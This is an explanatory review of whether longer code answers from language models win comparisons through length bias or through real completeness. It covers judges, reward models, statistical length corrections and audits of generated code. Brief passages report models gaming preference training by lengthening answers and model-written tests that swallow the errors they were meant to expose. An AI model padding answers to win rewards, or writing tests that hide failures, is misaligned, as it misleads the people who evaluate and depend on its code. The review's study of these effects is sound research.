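# Whether longer code answers reflect bias or genuine quality

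## What makes a code answer longer, and why the reason matters

People and automated systems compare code written by large language models in order to rank the models, pick the best of several programs, or train the next model. A *code answer* is the code, comments and surrounding prose that a model returns to a programming request, but not any hidden reasoning. The longer of two code answers to the same request sometimes wins the comparison, and researchers disagree about why. The extra lines may improve the answer, by handling an awkward input or explaining a choice, or they may only make it look thorough.

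Three terms distinguish these explanations. *Completeness* is how fully the answer covers what the task needs, including error handling, necessary explanation and edge cases (unusual but possible inputs). *Verbosity* is length that someone could remove without losing behaviour or useful information. *Length bias* is a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines length bias more loosely, as a tendency to favour responses of a particular length. By that definition, a judge who always correctly picks the more complete program looks biased whenever complete programs are longer.

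These comparisons use *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one request and a label saying which is better. Developers train a *reward model* on many such pairs until it gives preferred answers higher scores, then use the scores to select other models' outputs or to train those models. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two, without this training. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a study of human preferences over generated code, prompts its judge to decide which solution implements every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality", and allows a tie. The prompt also lists explanation and readability among the things to weigh, and explanation makes an answer longer. If a reward model favors longer answers, the models trained with it can come to produce them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality,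 cites an early finding that preference training raised rewards largely by lengthening answers, but notes that nobody had studied this mechanism directly for code quality.

### One function at three lengths

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of temperature readings. The sensor is sometimes offline, so the list can be empty. Here is a brief answer:

```python
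def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

A second answer adds a check:

```python
def average(readings):
    if not readings:
        raise ValueError("average needs at least one reading")
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

A third is much longer:

```python
def average(readings):
    # Start with a total of zero
    total = 0
    # Start with a count of zero
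    count = 0
    try:
        # Go through the readings one by one
        for reading in readings:
            # Add the reading to the total
            total += reading
            # Add one to the count
            count += 1
        # Divide the total by the count
        return total / count
    except Exception:
        # Return zero if anything goes wrong
        return 0
```

In the table, SLOC stands for source lines of code, a count that leaves out blank lines and comments.

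| Version | Lines | SLOC | Result for 18, 20, 22 | Result for an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 2 | 20.0 | stops with a division-by-zero error |
| Checked | 4 | 4 | 20.0 | stops with an error that names the cause |
| Commented | 17 | 10 | 20.0 | returns 0 |

The checked version follows Python's own convention. The standard library's mean function raises a StatisticsError on empty data (Python documentation, *statistics*), which is a more specific type of ValueError (Cafiero, 2023). The brief version also stops, but with an arithmetic error, so the caller has to work out that the readings were missing.

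The commented version is the dangerous one because zero degrees is a plausible temperature, so a chart built on this function would show a freezing hour that never happened. It also returns 0 if one reading arrives as the text "n/a", while the brief and checked versions stop with an error. The Python documentation advises programmers to catch exceptions as specifically as possible and let unexpected ones propagate. Catch-all handlers do have legitimate uses, and the Python Wiki gives the example of a program that undoes a half-finished transaction and then raises the error again. Replacing `return 0` with `raise` in the commented version would remove the danger and keep the function at 17 lines.

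Unless the user had asked for a zero when data is missing, the sensible order for these three answers is checked, brief, commented. No rule based only on length produces that order, because ranking the longest first puts the commented answer, the worst of the three, on top, and ranking the shortest first puts the brief answer above the checked one.

### Which part grew

A line count combines parts of a code answer that have little in common. Each part can be substance or verbosity, depending on what it does in the program.

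| Part | Substance when | Verbosity when |
|---|---|---|
| Core logic | the task fails without it | a built-in or existing function does the same in one line |
| Input checks | the bad input can really arrive | an earlier check already rules that input out |
| Error handling | it recovers, cleans up or reports what failed | it catches an error only to raise it again unchanged |
| Extra abstraction (helpers, classes, options) | several callers share it | it has one caller and merely forwards the call |
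| Unused code | rarely: an interface may require an empty method | nothing calls it |
| Comments | they give a reason, a unit or a promise to callers | they restate the next line |
| Usage examples or tests | they show a non-obvious call, or fail when the code is wrong | they repeat an existing test |
| Surrounding prose | it states an assumption or a limit | it retells the request or the code |

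The handler that returns 0 fits neither column. Verbose code can be removed without changing what the program does, but removing this handler makes the program behave better. Some extra length is therefore a defect, rather than useful or merely unnecessary.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure how often different factors make code longer. It examines patches (sets of edits to existing code) by coding agents, which are models that work through a software repository on their own. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, but were longer than the developer's own fix. Two language models assigned reasons for the extra length, with more than one allowed per patch. They identified wordy implementation in around 60% of the patches, changes beyond the request in 50–65%, defensive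 code and excessive documentation in 20–30% each, and over-engineering in about 10%.

The shares are helpful for describing how agents' patches differ from developers' fixes, but they can't establish that the differences were useless, even though at face value they point mostly to verbosity. The prompt required the judging models to treat the developer's fix as minimal and optimal, and its category for defensive code includes any input validation absent from that fix. If the reference solution were the two-line average, the check in the four-line one would count as bloat.

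Measured length also depends on whether tests are counted. Wang and colleagues left test files out of their measurements, but Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, kept them in. On the same benchmark, their median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 0.86 times as many on code alone. To separate needed edits from extra ones, they removed each block of a patch in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as extra if removing it broke nothing, and they also counted every test the agent had added. Tests made up 61% of these extra edits and documentation 13%. Many of the added tests were useful, since they caught 68.1% of the small bugs that Goel and colleagues planted, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

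A longer answer that includes tests still gives the user more to check because, as Wang and colleagues point out, tests are not independent evidence when the same model also wrote the program. The tests can also contain the same fault as the commented average. *BreakGuard* (2026), which used model-written tests to detect breaking changes in software libraries, found that models often wrapped the library call in a block that caught and suppressed the error the test was meant to reveal.

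For abstraction, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts a new helper as required if the function under repair calls it. This test is easy to apply but rather generous, since a pointless wrapper also passes. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, gives its model stricter instructions because over-abstracted code is harder to debug and maintain, though this is the designers' judgement and not a measurement. The same instructions require full documentation on public methods, because other programmers depend on them. Unused code is easier to judge than abstraction. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found empty classes and methods to be a frequent minor flaw in Java from several models.

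The value of comments and prose depends most on the reader. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared hard-to-read code written by humans and by models. The human code most often lacked comments or a consistent style, while the model code was too complex and had redundant comments. Rewarding more comments would therefore improve the human code but make the model code worse. The gap is wider in the prose around code. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) examined answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits, and flagged 65.7% of model answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of accepted human answers. It also found that model answers came across as more readable, which is roughly what one would expect if readers can mistake padding for quality.

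### Why code is not like chat

Unlike a chat reply, a program can be run to see whether it works. *Hidden tests*, which the program's author (human or model) does not see, decide whether it passes. All three versions of the average pass a test with the readings 18, 20 and 22, but only the checked version also passes a test that expects a ValueError for an empty list.

*Foundational Autoraters* (2024) analysed RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and found that its labels favour the longer output in 79.1% of chat pairs but only 35.7% of coding pairs. A reward model that had learned from chat to prefer longer answers would therefore get most of the coding pairs wrong. Evidence about length in chat needs care when applied to code.

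Tests check only part of a program's quality, however. When Goel and colleagues removed blocks one at a time from developers' own fixes, the benchmark's tests still passed for 434 of 1,317 blocks, about a third. But when they tried further inputs on 432 of those blocks, removal changed the program's behaviour in 84% of cases. An input check can look unnecessary in the same way, because its effect shows only when the program receives an unusual input. Behavioural tests also can't detect the removal of comments, whether the seven in the commented average or one good comment elsewhere.

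Extra lines of code also create more work than extra lines of chat, which a reader can skim and forget. A programmer has to review each added line before accepting it, then maintain it for as long as the program is in use. Goel and colleagues cite older software-engineering studies in which larger changes predicted more defects and took longer to review. A fair evaluator may therefore prefer the shorter of two programs that behave identically.

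### Bias, substance, or the part that grew

People who see bias can point to long programs that score well but don't work. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a reward model for code, and its failure analysis compares the model's scores with the results of running the programs. In 347 sets of attempts, the top-scored program failed, and these programs were 28% longer than the top-scored programs that worked. In another 166 sets, the lowest-scored program was correct, and these programs were about half as long as the incorrect lowest-scored programs in other sets. This is direct evidence from code, but each set has only one top-scored program, so the comparison is between different sets. Harder problems may need longer programs and also cause more attempts to fail.

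The opposing view is that length reflects content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a chat answer into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information the answer contains. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when they repeated the same answer three times, which added length but no information, its win rate fell below that of the original. A judge that responded to length alone would have preferred the repeated version. Their measure of information does rise with word count, so it can't fully separate useful detail from padding. Still, the point applies to code, because a program that handles the empty list needs lines that the brief version lacks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*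 (2025), which proposes a correction for length, also acknowledges that humans often favour detailed responses and that some users explicitly ask for them.

Bias can also favour the shorter answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses, scored them lower, and even ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones. The equivalent mistake in code would be to rank the brief average function above the one with the check because it is two lines shorter.

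An intermediate view is that the answer depends on which part of the code grew, and the most useful data on this come from Goel and colleagues. They took 3,559 blocks of agent code whose removal left the tests passing, and ran further inputs through the agent's patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's fix. For 35.5% of the blocks, the developer's fix behaved like the full patch, so the block contributed correct behaviour that the tests had missed. For 44.6%, it behaved like the patch without the block, which means the agent had made a change nobody asked for. Just 11.5% made no difference on any input tried. The exact shares are open to argument because a language model wrote the inputs and the method treats the behaviour of the developer's fix as the standard. Still, the results fit equally poorly with the ideas that extra code is mostly padding and that it is mostly diligence.

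Judges may respond to both substance and length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave language-model judges 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one was mostly filler, and other pairs in which the longer one was more complete. Three judges favored the padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same three picked the more complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

Ordinary comparisons rarely separate length from quality. In the original human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which did not concern code, the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, but those votes don't show which property they were choosing. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked the annotators to judge again. They still could not separate length bias from quality, because longer outputs may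 contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a new length may change its quality.

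## How statistics can separate length from quality

The check for an empty list improved the temperature function and made it two lines longer. A programmer who prefers that version may be responding to the check, to the extra length, or to both. Length bias accounts only for the votes that a more complete answer wins by being longer, whatever the extra lines contain.

Vote records usually include each answer's length, which a computer can count, but rarely its completeness, which someone would have to judge. A regression (a formula fitted to predict votes from recorded features) then attributes some of the effect of completeness to length, an error known as omitted-variable bias. In the simplest linear case, suppose one unit of completeness adds *a* to an answer's appeal, one unit of length adds *b*, and an answer that is one unit longer is on average *d* units more complete. A regression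 on length alone will estimate the effect of length as *b* + *ad*, where *b* is voters' bias toward length and *ad* is the effect of the added completeness. "Controlling for length" by subtracting the whole estimate removes both, which underrates a model that writes long answers because it is thorough.

The regression can also understate the bias. This happens if weak models pad their wrong answers, because longer answers are then less complete on average and *d* is negative.

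### One hundred votes

Suppose programmers vote on 100 pairs of code answers, and hidden tests establish which answers are correct. The numbers here are invented.

| Correct answer | Pairs | Votes for the longer answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| Only the shorter | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All pairs | 100 | 77 | 77% |

The longer answer wins 77% of the votes, but this is not strong evidence of bias. A voter who ignored length, always picked the correct answer, and tossed a coin when both were correct would choose the longer answer in about 75 of the 100 pairs, because it is so often the only correct one.

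The 30 pairs in which both answers pass are more informative, because correctness can't explain the choice. The longer answer wins 60% of these pairs, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A regression that included length but not correctness would have estimated the effect of length as 77 to 23, or about 3.3 to 1.

The test results also give a judge's *accuracy gap*, which is its accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases has a gap of zero, and one that always picks the longer answer has a gap of 100 percentage points. These voters are right in 55 of the 60 pairs where only the longer answer is correct (92%) and in 6 of the 10 where only the shorter one is (60%), so their gap is 32 points. It's a coincidence that this 60% matches the figure for pairs where both answers are correct.

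The accuracy gap can appear even when length has no influence on voters, because some mistakes are easier to see than others. If short answers usually fail because they lack an obvious feature, while long answers fail through subtle arithmetic errors, voters will choose correctly more often when the longer answer is right.

The gap can also arise because a judge favors something that comes with length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had an accuracy gap of 32.9 points for length, measured against human preferences. The gap for informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, was 59.0 points. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap fell to 44.6 points. Across four models and two benchmarks, the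 informativeness gap in such pairs ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

The preference for length was therefore partly a preference for answers that seemed to offer more. Preferring such answers is still a fault when they are wrong, and equalising length leaves most of that preference in place. The commented function for computing an average, with its error handler, has the same kind of appeal.

Even the 60% among equally correct pairs in the invented votes doesn't prove bias. Two programs that pass the same tests are equal only in what the tests cover, and tests without an empty list can't distinguish the brief average function from the checked one. The longer answer may also explain an assumption or use clearer names, which no behavioural test detects. An even split wouldn't have ruled out bias either, because a preference for long answers could have cancelled out a preference for tidy code.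 With only 30 pairs, the result could also be chance, since a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 30 tosses about 18% of the time.

### Bradley-Terry and style control

Most comparisons of models have no test results attached. In Chatbot Arena, for example, people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each language model a single strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

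$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 0.7 gives about 67%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

*Style control* adds the length and formatting of the two answers to this formula. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, set out the version below. With length as the only style feature, it is:

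$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}\right)$$

The coefficient γ measures how strongly a difference in length goes with winning. Li and colleagues add similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and normalising puts the different style features on a common scale. They divide the difference in length by the combined length because the same difference matters more between short answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by 2% of their combined length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. The brief and checked average functions also differ by 33% when counted in lines.

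Once the computer has estimated the strengths and γ together, the ranking uses only the strengths. This amounts to setting *z* to zero, so the ranking predicts how people would vote if all answers had the same style. Nobody has voted on such answers. It is also ambiguous what giving answers the same style would involve. Someone could make the two-line average function as long as the four-line one by adding two needless comments or by adding the missing check, and the formula treats these as the same change.

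The regression already accounts for each model's overall strength, so it estimates γ from how results between the same two models vary when one answer is longer than usual. If a model tends to win when it writes more because its longer answers cover more edge cases, the regression attributes those wins to length. Style control then subtracts the same effect from every vote, which lowers the scores of habitually thorough models the most.

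Li and colleagues tested style control on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, many of them technical, that uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. When they told Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its answers grew from an average of 606 tokens to 834, and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. The same reversal occurred with Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

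Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the controlled scores by making answers longer. Their results support this conclusion for the instructions they tried, but don't establish whether the added detail was useful. If it was, controlling for length penalized an improvement.

They also report that style control raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking from 94.4% to 98.6%. However, both rankings had the same kind of adjustment, so they would still agree even if it removed credit that longer answers deserved.

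### Length-controlled win rates

An earlier correction applies the same idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers the model being tested. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what this rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a way for the model to influence the judge that should not count toward its score.

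Their regression has three terms. One represents the difference in strength between the two models, another the difference in length, and the third how hard the particular instruction is. The length term is

$$\phi \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}\right)$$

where *m* is the tested model and *b* the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set this term to zero, and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

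The uncorrected benchmark was very sensitive to length. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After length control, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the LLM judge favored length more than human voters did, though it doesn't show that the human voters were unbiased.

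Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The judge gave the altered set a win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of length control raised it to 25.9%. Every bad answer was short, so the regression attributed the failures to length and predicted how well the model would do at full length. The researchers reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2% by penalizing large length coefficients. This is an extreme case of the omitted-variable problem, as the answers were short because their content had been removed.

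*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points to another condition the correction needs, called positivity: every model must produce at least some long answers and some short ones. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how it performs at equal length, so the corrected rate depends on the assumed shape of the length term. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether models meet this condition.

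### When extra length carries information

The correction assumes that the effect of length is undesirable. Hu and colleagues dispute this. They treat answer quality as the sum of desirability and information mass, and measure information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information a text holds given the request. They argue that length influences the judge mainly by adding information, and that removing its effect therefore also removes credit for that information.

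Their experiments show that longer answers don't always win. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail lost badly to the originals, although the two sets had similar entropy. They also had GPT-4 write answers in set length ranges. Its win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2% for 600–800 words, but fell to 67.0% for 800–1,000 words.

They then compared the judge's win rates with the votes of 25 people who work on language models in industry or research. The table gives the results when GPT-4 received different instructions.

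| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human votes | LLM judge | LLM judge with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Length control moved the judge's scores further from the human votes in every row. It reversed the order of the last two rows and put the answers people liked best slightly below the baseline. This doesn't contradict the improved correlation that Dubois and colleagues found. They ranked 38 different models, whereas Hu and colleagues gave one model instructions that changed both the length and the content of its answers. A length correction is most likely to remove real differences in that second case. However, we can't tell from the human votes who is right, because the voters may have had a length bias too.

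Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead of correcting for length afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has baseline answers in five 200-word bands and compares each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same band. People still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers in 58.9% of these comparisons, down from 66.7% against the ordinary baseline. So the better instructions had improved the answers beyond making them longer.

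Matching answers by length can also help test whether training improves a model beyond making its answers longer. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs, lengthened the average answer of the largest TÜLU 2 model from 184 words to 267. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of matching length, so most of the improvement remained when length was equal.

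Matching answers by length can itself lower their quality. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to write 200 words when the request needs 500 may produce a worse answer than it normally would. The problem is more serious for code, because a task may have no correct solution below a certain length.

### How the estimates move

A regression's estimate for length also depends on which other features it includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) demonstrates this unusually clearly with about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The same statistical problem arises with votes on code, but the sizes of the effects don't carry over, because the Compar:IA votes come from general conversations in French. Votes on coding requests need an analysis of their own.

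The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. A 10% increase in the odds turns a 50% chance of winning into about 52%. Every column adjusts for differences in strength between the models.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
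| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The apparent effect of bold text falls by more than half from the first column to the last, and the estimate for lists falls nearly to zero. The last column covers somewhat fewer votes because some answers lacked language measurements, but this doesn't explain the drop for bold, since its estimate on the same smaller set was 20.4% with formatting features alone. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so if a regression leaves out one of these features, the estimates for the others will include part of its effect.

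When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features, it had the largest coefficient, but this also shrank considerably once they included measures of language such as vocabulary variety. In the full regression, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 8.3%. The increase was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. This could be because short answers lack something more often than long ones do, but it would also fit a bias that fades as answers grow. None of the features in the regression measured correctness or completeness, and including them might have changed the estimate again.

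The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. If the adjustment removed only bias, the new ranking might agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven such benchmarks, and on six the fully adjusted ranking agreed less well than the raw one. The exception was Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, where the comparison covered just ten models. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't show that the adjustment made the ranking a better or worse measure of ability.

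Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings and state what the adjustment removes. They also call for experiments that randomly vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed.

### Building the comparison

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two answers written to differ in length or substance, but not both. Experiments with these pairs avoid the need to guess what length is a proxy for. Pairs that differ only in length test for length bias, and pairs that differ only in substance test whether an evaluator notices completeness when the answers are equally long.

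For the first kind, someone could take the checked average function and add a comment above each line that repeats what the line does. The function behaves the same, and a competent reader learns nothing new from the comments. If evaluators see the two versions in random order and pick the longer one well over half the time, they are biased towards length, or at least towards comments.

For the second kind, the checked function could face this one:

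```python
def average(readings):
    total = sum(readings)
    count = len(readings)
    return total / count
```

Both functions have four lines, but this one still stops with a division-by-zero error when the list is empty. An evaluator who prefers the checked version can't be responding to the number of lines. The checked version does have more characters because of its error message, so a stricter pair would also match character counts.

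An evaluator may pass one test and fail the other. If it prefers both the repeated comments and the check, it responds to both length and completeness. If it rejects the comments but shows no preference for the check, it may just like short code. Ordinary votes mix these cases, and a single length coefficient can't separate them. Developers can also use counterfactual pairs to train reward models.

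It is hard to change an answer's length without changing anything else. The answers that Hu and colleagues repeated three times were also less coherent, so their lower win rate reflects both any preference for length and a justified dislike of repetition. Adding comments poses a similar problem because their value depends on the reader. With code, unlike chat, a researcher can run the original and lengthened programs on many inputs to check that they behave alike. Comments are safer additions than new branches or error handlers, whose effects may appear only on inputs that nobody tried.

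## What the extra lines contain: audits of generated code

Researchers can audit generated code to find out what the extra lines do, which they can't learn from votes and answer lengths alone. Their audits give some support to both explanations of length. Generated programs often lack checks that a human developer included, so a longer answer may well be better. But they also contain a lot of repeated and needless code.

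### Checks that models leave out

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' versions of 230 Java functions from open-source projects with versions written by four open models. The models were small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters. Each produced 153 to 172 functions that compiled and 79 to 112 that passed the tests.

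For every function that compiled, the researchers counted the distinct conditions, such as `x > 5` or a check that an object exists. The developers' functions had about two on average, and the models' had 1.4 to 1.8. They then scored each function for robustness. If *A* is the set of conditions in the model's function and *B* the set in the developer's, the score is

$$\frac{|A \cap B| + |A \setminus B|}{|B|} - 1 = \frac{|A|}{|B|} - 1$$

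The first term counts the conditions that both functions share, and the second counts the model's additional ones. The two terms have equal weight, so the score depends only on how many conditions each function has. The two-line version scores −1 against the checked average function. Adding a pointless condition would raise its score to 0, although the function would still fail on an empty list. So the 43.1% of generated functions that Li, He and colleagues report as less robust than the developers' are those with fewer conditions. Another 42.9% had the same number and 14.1% had more.

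Their manual review is better evidence. The researchers read 400 of the low-scoring functions and labelled the problems in each. About 90% of the problems were missing conditions, most often a check for null, Java's marker for an absent object. In about 70% of cases, the first problem was at the function's opening line, where programmers usually reject bad input. The researchers had capped answers at 300 tokens, but the cap can't explain omissions so early in a function. They still judged each function against the developer's version, so a check could count as missing even if no caller ever passes a null.

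The models often came close to writing the check. The researchers looked at 250 places where a condition was missing, and in 69% of them `if` was among the model's three most probable next tokens. The models didn't write it because the researchers had set them to always take the most probable token. Developers who build preference pairs often sample two answers from the same model with some randomness, so one answer may open with the check while the other omits it. In such a pair, the longer answer would be more complete.

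Larger models may omit fewer checks. Of the two Qwen models in the study, the one with 1.5 billion parameters wrote fewer conditions than the developer in 45.8% of its functions, compared with 33.9% for the one with seven billion. But size doesn't remove the problem. Li, He and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, RobustAPI, in which 62% of GPT-4's Java code misused a library interface, although that category is broader than missing checks.

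### Errors that the original tests missed

HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, has an average of just 7.7 tests per task, so a missing check can go unnoticed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined HumanEval solutions by six models from 2022 and 2023, and found 19 that passed every test but were not fully correct. One of them, by GPT-3.5, writes a number in a different base. Laid out more plainly, it works like this:

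```python
def change_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits
```

When `x` is zero the loop never runs, so the function returns an empty string instead of "0". Two more lines at the top would fix it. This is the same kind of omission as the missing check for an empty list of temperatures.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a testing framework that searches for such cases automatically. EvalPlus gets some test inputs from a language model and creates others by altering existing ones. HumanEval+, the extended version of the HumanEval benchmark, has about 80 times as many tests as the original. According to *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023), the evaluation covered 14 models, including GPT-4. The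 new tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the old ones had accepted.

*Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) treats a large drop in score between the two benchmarks as a sign of fragile code. That is reasonable, but the drop doesn't measure how many lines are missing. A solution can fail the added tests because it lacks a check or because its whole method is wrong, and only a missing check is likely to make the code too short. Many of the added tests are also redundant. The EvalPlus team cut HumanEval+ to a forty-seventh of its size and found the smaller version about as effective.

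### How many failures a few lines would repair

Some omissions take no extra lines to repair. Another HumanEval task asks for the sum of the squares of the odd positive whole numbers in a list. The solution by CodeGen, one of the older models, also included decimals such as 1.5. The correct version adds a third condition to a line that already had two, so both versions have the same line count.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues analysed 557 wrong solutions written by language models and found that most errors spanned several lines and often required substantial restructuring. They kept each model's approach when repairing its code, instead of substituting the benchmark's solution, so the repairs weren't large just because the two approaches differed. However, InCoder and SantaCoder, which solved fewer than 15% of the tasks, produced 283 of the 557 solutions, while GPT-4 produced 18. The finding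 is therefore mostly about weak models, and stronger ones may make errors that are easier to fix.

Li, He and colleagues test the idea more directly with RobGen, a framework that adds conditions to generated code, to see whether more programs pass. One part raises the probability of `if` whenever that token is already among the top three. The other checks the first line of a finished function and, if it has no condition, inserts an `if` and lets the model complete it. The table gives the results they highlight for each model. The numbers of tasks passed come from applying their percentages to the 230 tasks.

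| Model | Method | Conditions per function | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | both | 1.37 → 3.32 | 79 → 86 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | raise probability | 1.45 → 2.99 | 105 → 110 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | raise probability | 1.97 → 5.40 | 90 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | both | 1.76 → 3.22 | 112 → 108 |
| StarCoder2-7B | insert afterwards | 1.83 → 2.47 | 96 → 90 |

Every model's code ended up with more conditions than the developers' functions, which averaged 2.03. The best result was a net gain of seven tasks out of 151 failures, or under 5%, and three of the five models passed fewer tasks than before. Some of the new checks may matter on inputs the tests didn't cover, so the pass rates could understate the benefit. But the pass rates don't support the idea that most failing programs need only a few more checks to be correct.

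Small edits of any kind seem to repair a somewhat larger share. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gave six models 1,651 programming-contest problems and, when a program failed, told the model why, up to twice. The pass rate for a single answer rose by about five percentage points, a gain equal to at most about a tenth of the failures. It rose mainly because fewer programs failed to compile. The researchers describe the edits as small and local, such as adding a missing import.

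### How SlopCodeBench measures verbosity

The main evidence for needless length comes from coding agents working on larger programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 36 projects, each of which grows over three to eight stages. At every stage the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation. One project begins as a tool that searches Python files for text, and later stages add other programming languages and more complicated search patterns. Hidden tests check only what the program does, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

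The researchers define verbosity as a share of lines:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code}}{\text{all lines}}$$

The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, and a program matches these rules against the structure of the code. The rules come from verbose code the researchers had observed, from best practice, and from bad habits that people commonly complain about on social media. A separate analysis finds blocks that repeat one another. A line that matches a rule and also belongs to a repeated block counts once.

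Agents averaged 0.44 on this measure, and the 473 open-source Python repositories averaged 0.19. The claim that agent code is 2.3 times as verbose as human code comes from these averages. It doesn't mean that the agents' programs were 2.3 times as long, because a program could double in length and keep the same score if its share of wasteful lines stayed the same.

The gap is wide and fairly consistent. Hobby projects averaged 0.21 and the most popular repositories 0.19. Only 18 of the 473 exceeded the agents' mean. Among the models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average, 0.32, and Kimi K2.6 the highest, 0.51.

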